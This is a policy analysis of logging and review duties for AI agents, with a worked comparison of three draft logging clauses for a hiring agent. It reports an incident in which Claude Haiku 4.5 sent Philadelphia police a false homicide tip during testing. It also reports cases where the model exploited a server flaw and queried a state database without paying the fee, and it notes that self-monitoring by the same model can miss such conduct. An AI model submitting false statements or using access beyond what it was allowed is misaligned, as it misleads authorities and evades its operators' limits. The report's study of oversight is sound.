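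Reading the flagged transcripts at two minutes each would have taken people about 300,000 hours, or roughly 170 years of full-time work. Review at this scale has to be automated, but that meant Anthropic relied on Claude to check Claude's conduct. A model that tends to excuse a certain behaviour might miss it in a transcript. METR's request for records, which came from people outside the company, exposed the gap in the first search.

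### A false police tip found after two months

On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one of those pages had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

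Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They found the message in the website's tip records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

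The police and Anthropic each had a record of the tip, but for more than two months neither record led anyone to act. The police record looked like an anonymous message from a member of the public, and nothing in it pointed to an AI company. Only Anthropic's log could connect the tip to a model, so without it the source would probably have stayed unknown. But keeping the log longer or making it more detailed would not have led to an earlier discovery. Able Laboratories had the same weakness, because its audit trails went unread.

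The log also changed how the incident was interpreted. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent's actions are enough to show what it is capable of, but judging whether it cheated also requires the instructions and limits it was given. Read alone, the tip looks like an attempt to deceive the police. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The company concluded that Claude was probably producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, and added that its view might change. Outsiders have to take this conclusion largely on trust because they have seen Anthropic's account but not the full log.

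The tip was one of several unintended actions in the October report. In others, Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a university's server and used an access token to query a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and said it had notified every government agency involved. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification.

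The AI Act's logging duty would probably not have covered the incident, since it happened in an internal test of a general-purpose model, not in a hiring tool or a credit scorer. The incident's lesson for that duty is about reviewing logs, for which Article 26 sets no deadline.

### One logging duty drafted in three forms

Suppose a regulator wants records from an AI agent that handles job applications. The agent reads CVs, answers applicants' questions, scores applications, books interviews and sends rejections. A prescriptive clause could read:

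> The employer must record every prompt, message, tool call and result, and all of the agent's written reasoning, in a hash-chained log with time stamps accurate to one second. It must keep the log for three years.

An outcome-based clause would leave the method open:

> For three years after each application, the employer must be able to show an inspector, within ten working days, what the agent did with the application, who or what authorised it, and why the application succeeded or failed.

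Article 12 takes a similar approach. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) interprets it together with the Act's preamble on traceability.

The third form is a short list of required items that grows with the effect on the applicant:

> For each action on an application, the employer must record the items listed for the agent's role and keep them for the stated period.

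| Agent's role | Items to record | Keep for |
|---|---|---|
| Assisting: answers questions, books interviews for people a recruiter has chosen | Time, agent version, application code, action, and the person or written policy that authorised it | 6 months |
| Ranking: scores applications that a recruiter then reads | The items above, plus the stored application, score, threshold and recruiter's decision | 2 years |
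| Deciding: ends an application that no recruiter has read | The items above except the recruiter's decision, plus the main factors in the score and the message sent; a person must also review one rejection in every 100 | 3 years |

The list includes authorisation for every role because that was the item missing from the public records of all three coding incidents.

Storage is as cheap here as it was for the CV screener, so it barely affects how the three forms compare on cost. Under the prescriptive clause, the main costs would be making every supplier's tool export its data in the required form and protecting three years of applicants' private messages. Under the fixed list, the main cost is staff review. If the agent rejects 60,000 people a year on its own, staff must check 600 of those decisions, which costs €3,200 a year at ten minutes each and €32 an hour. The outcome-based clause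 could be the cheapest for an employer that already keeps good records. Other employers would have to pay someone to judge how much record-keeping is enough, without knowing whether an inspector would agree.

The value of the evidence depends on the complaint. An applicant with a four-year career break might challenge her rejection 18 months later. The fixed list would give an investigator her score, the threshold, the main factors and the agent's version, in the same format as everyone else's. The investigator could then compare all 60,000 rejections to check whether career breaks lowered scores. The prescriptive log would hold more about her case, but someone would have to extract the scores from the surrounding text before comparing them. Under the outcome-based clause, the investigator would get the employer's explanation, which might be excellent or might be a short legal statement of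 little use.

The fixed list would be less useful for a different complaint. If the agent had asked an applicant in a chat whether she planned to have children, the list would show that it had sent her a message at 14:05, but not the text of the message. Only the prescriptive log would be certain to contain the question.

| | Prescriptive | Outcome-based | Fixed list with tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
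| Main cost | Software changes and privacy protection | Deciding and defending what is enough | Reviewing a sample of rejections |
| Best evidence | The exact words of any exchange | Depends on the employer | Comparisons across many applicants |
| Easiest evasion | Make the decision in another tool that the clause does not cover | Write a plausible explanation afterwards | Claim a lower tier |

Employers could evade the two clauses in different ways, so each clause would need its own countermeasure. An employer could avoid the prescriptive clause by filtering applicants in a separate spreadsheet before the agent sees them. A regulator could prevent this by covering the whole hiring process, but the clause would then reach ordinary office software, as Part 11 did. Under the outcome-based clause, the employer could ask a language model to write a plausible reason for any rejection, and an inspector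 would struggle to tell it from the real reason.

With the fixed list, the employer might call the agent a scheduling assistant even though it rejects people by never offering them an interview. The table guards against this by defining each role by what happened to the application, so if no recruiter read it, the agent made the decision. Inspectors could also compare the number of applications received with the number in the log, which would be harder under either of the other clauses.

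The fixed list is the best starting point for this agent. It should have to be revised every two years, and inspectors should be able to order fuller logging after a complaint. A list suits hiring because investigators know in advance what they will want to compare. It is harder to write one for an agent that browses the open web, since nobody can list everything the agent might do. For example, Anthropic's instructions to Claude Haiku 4.5 were a short list of forbidden actions that left out submitting forms.
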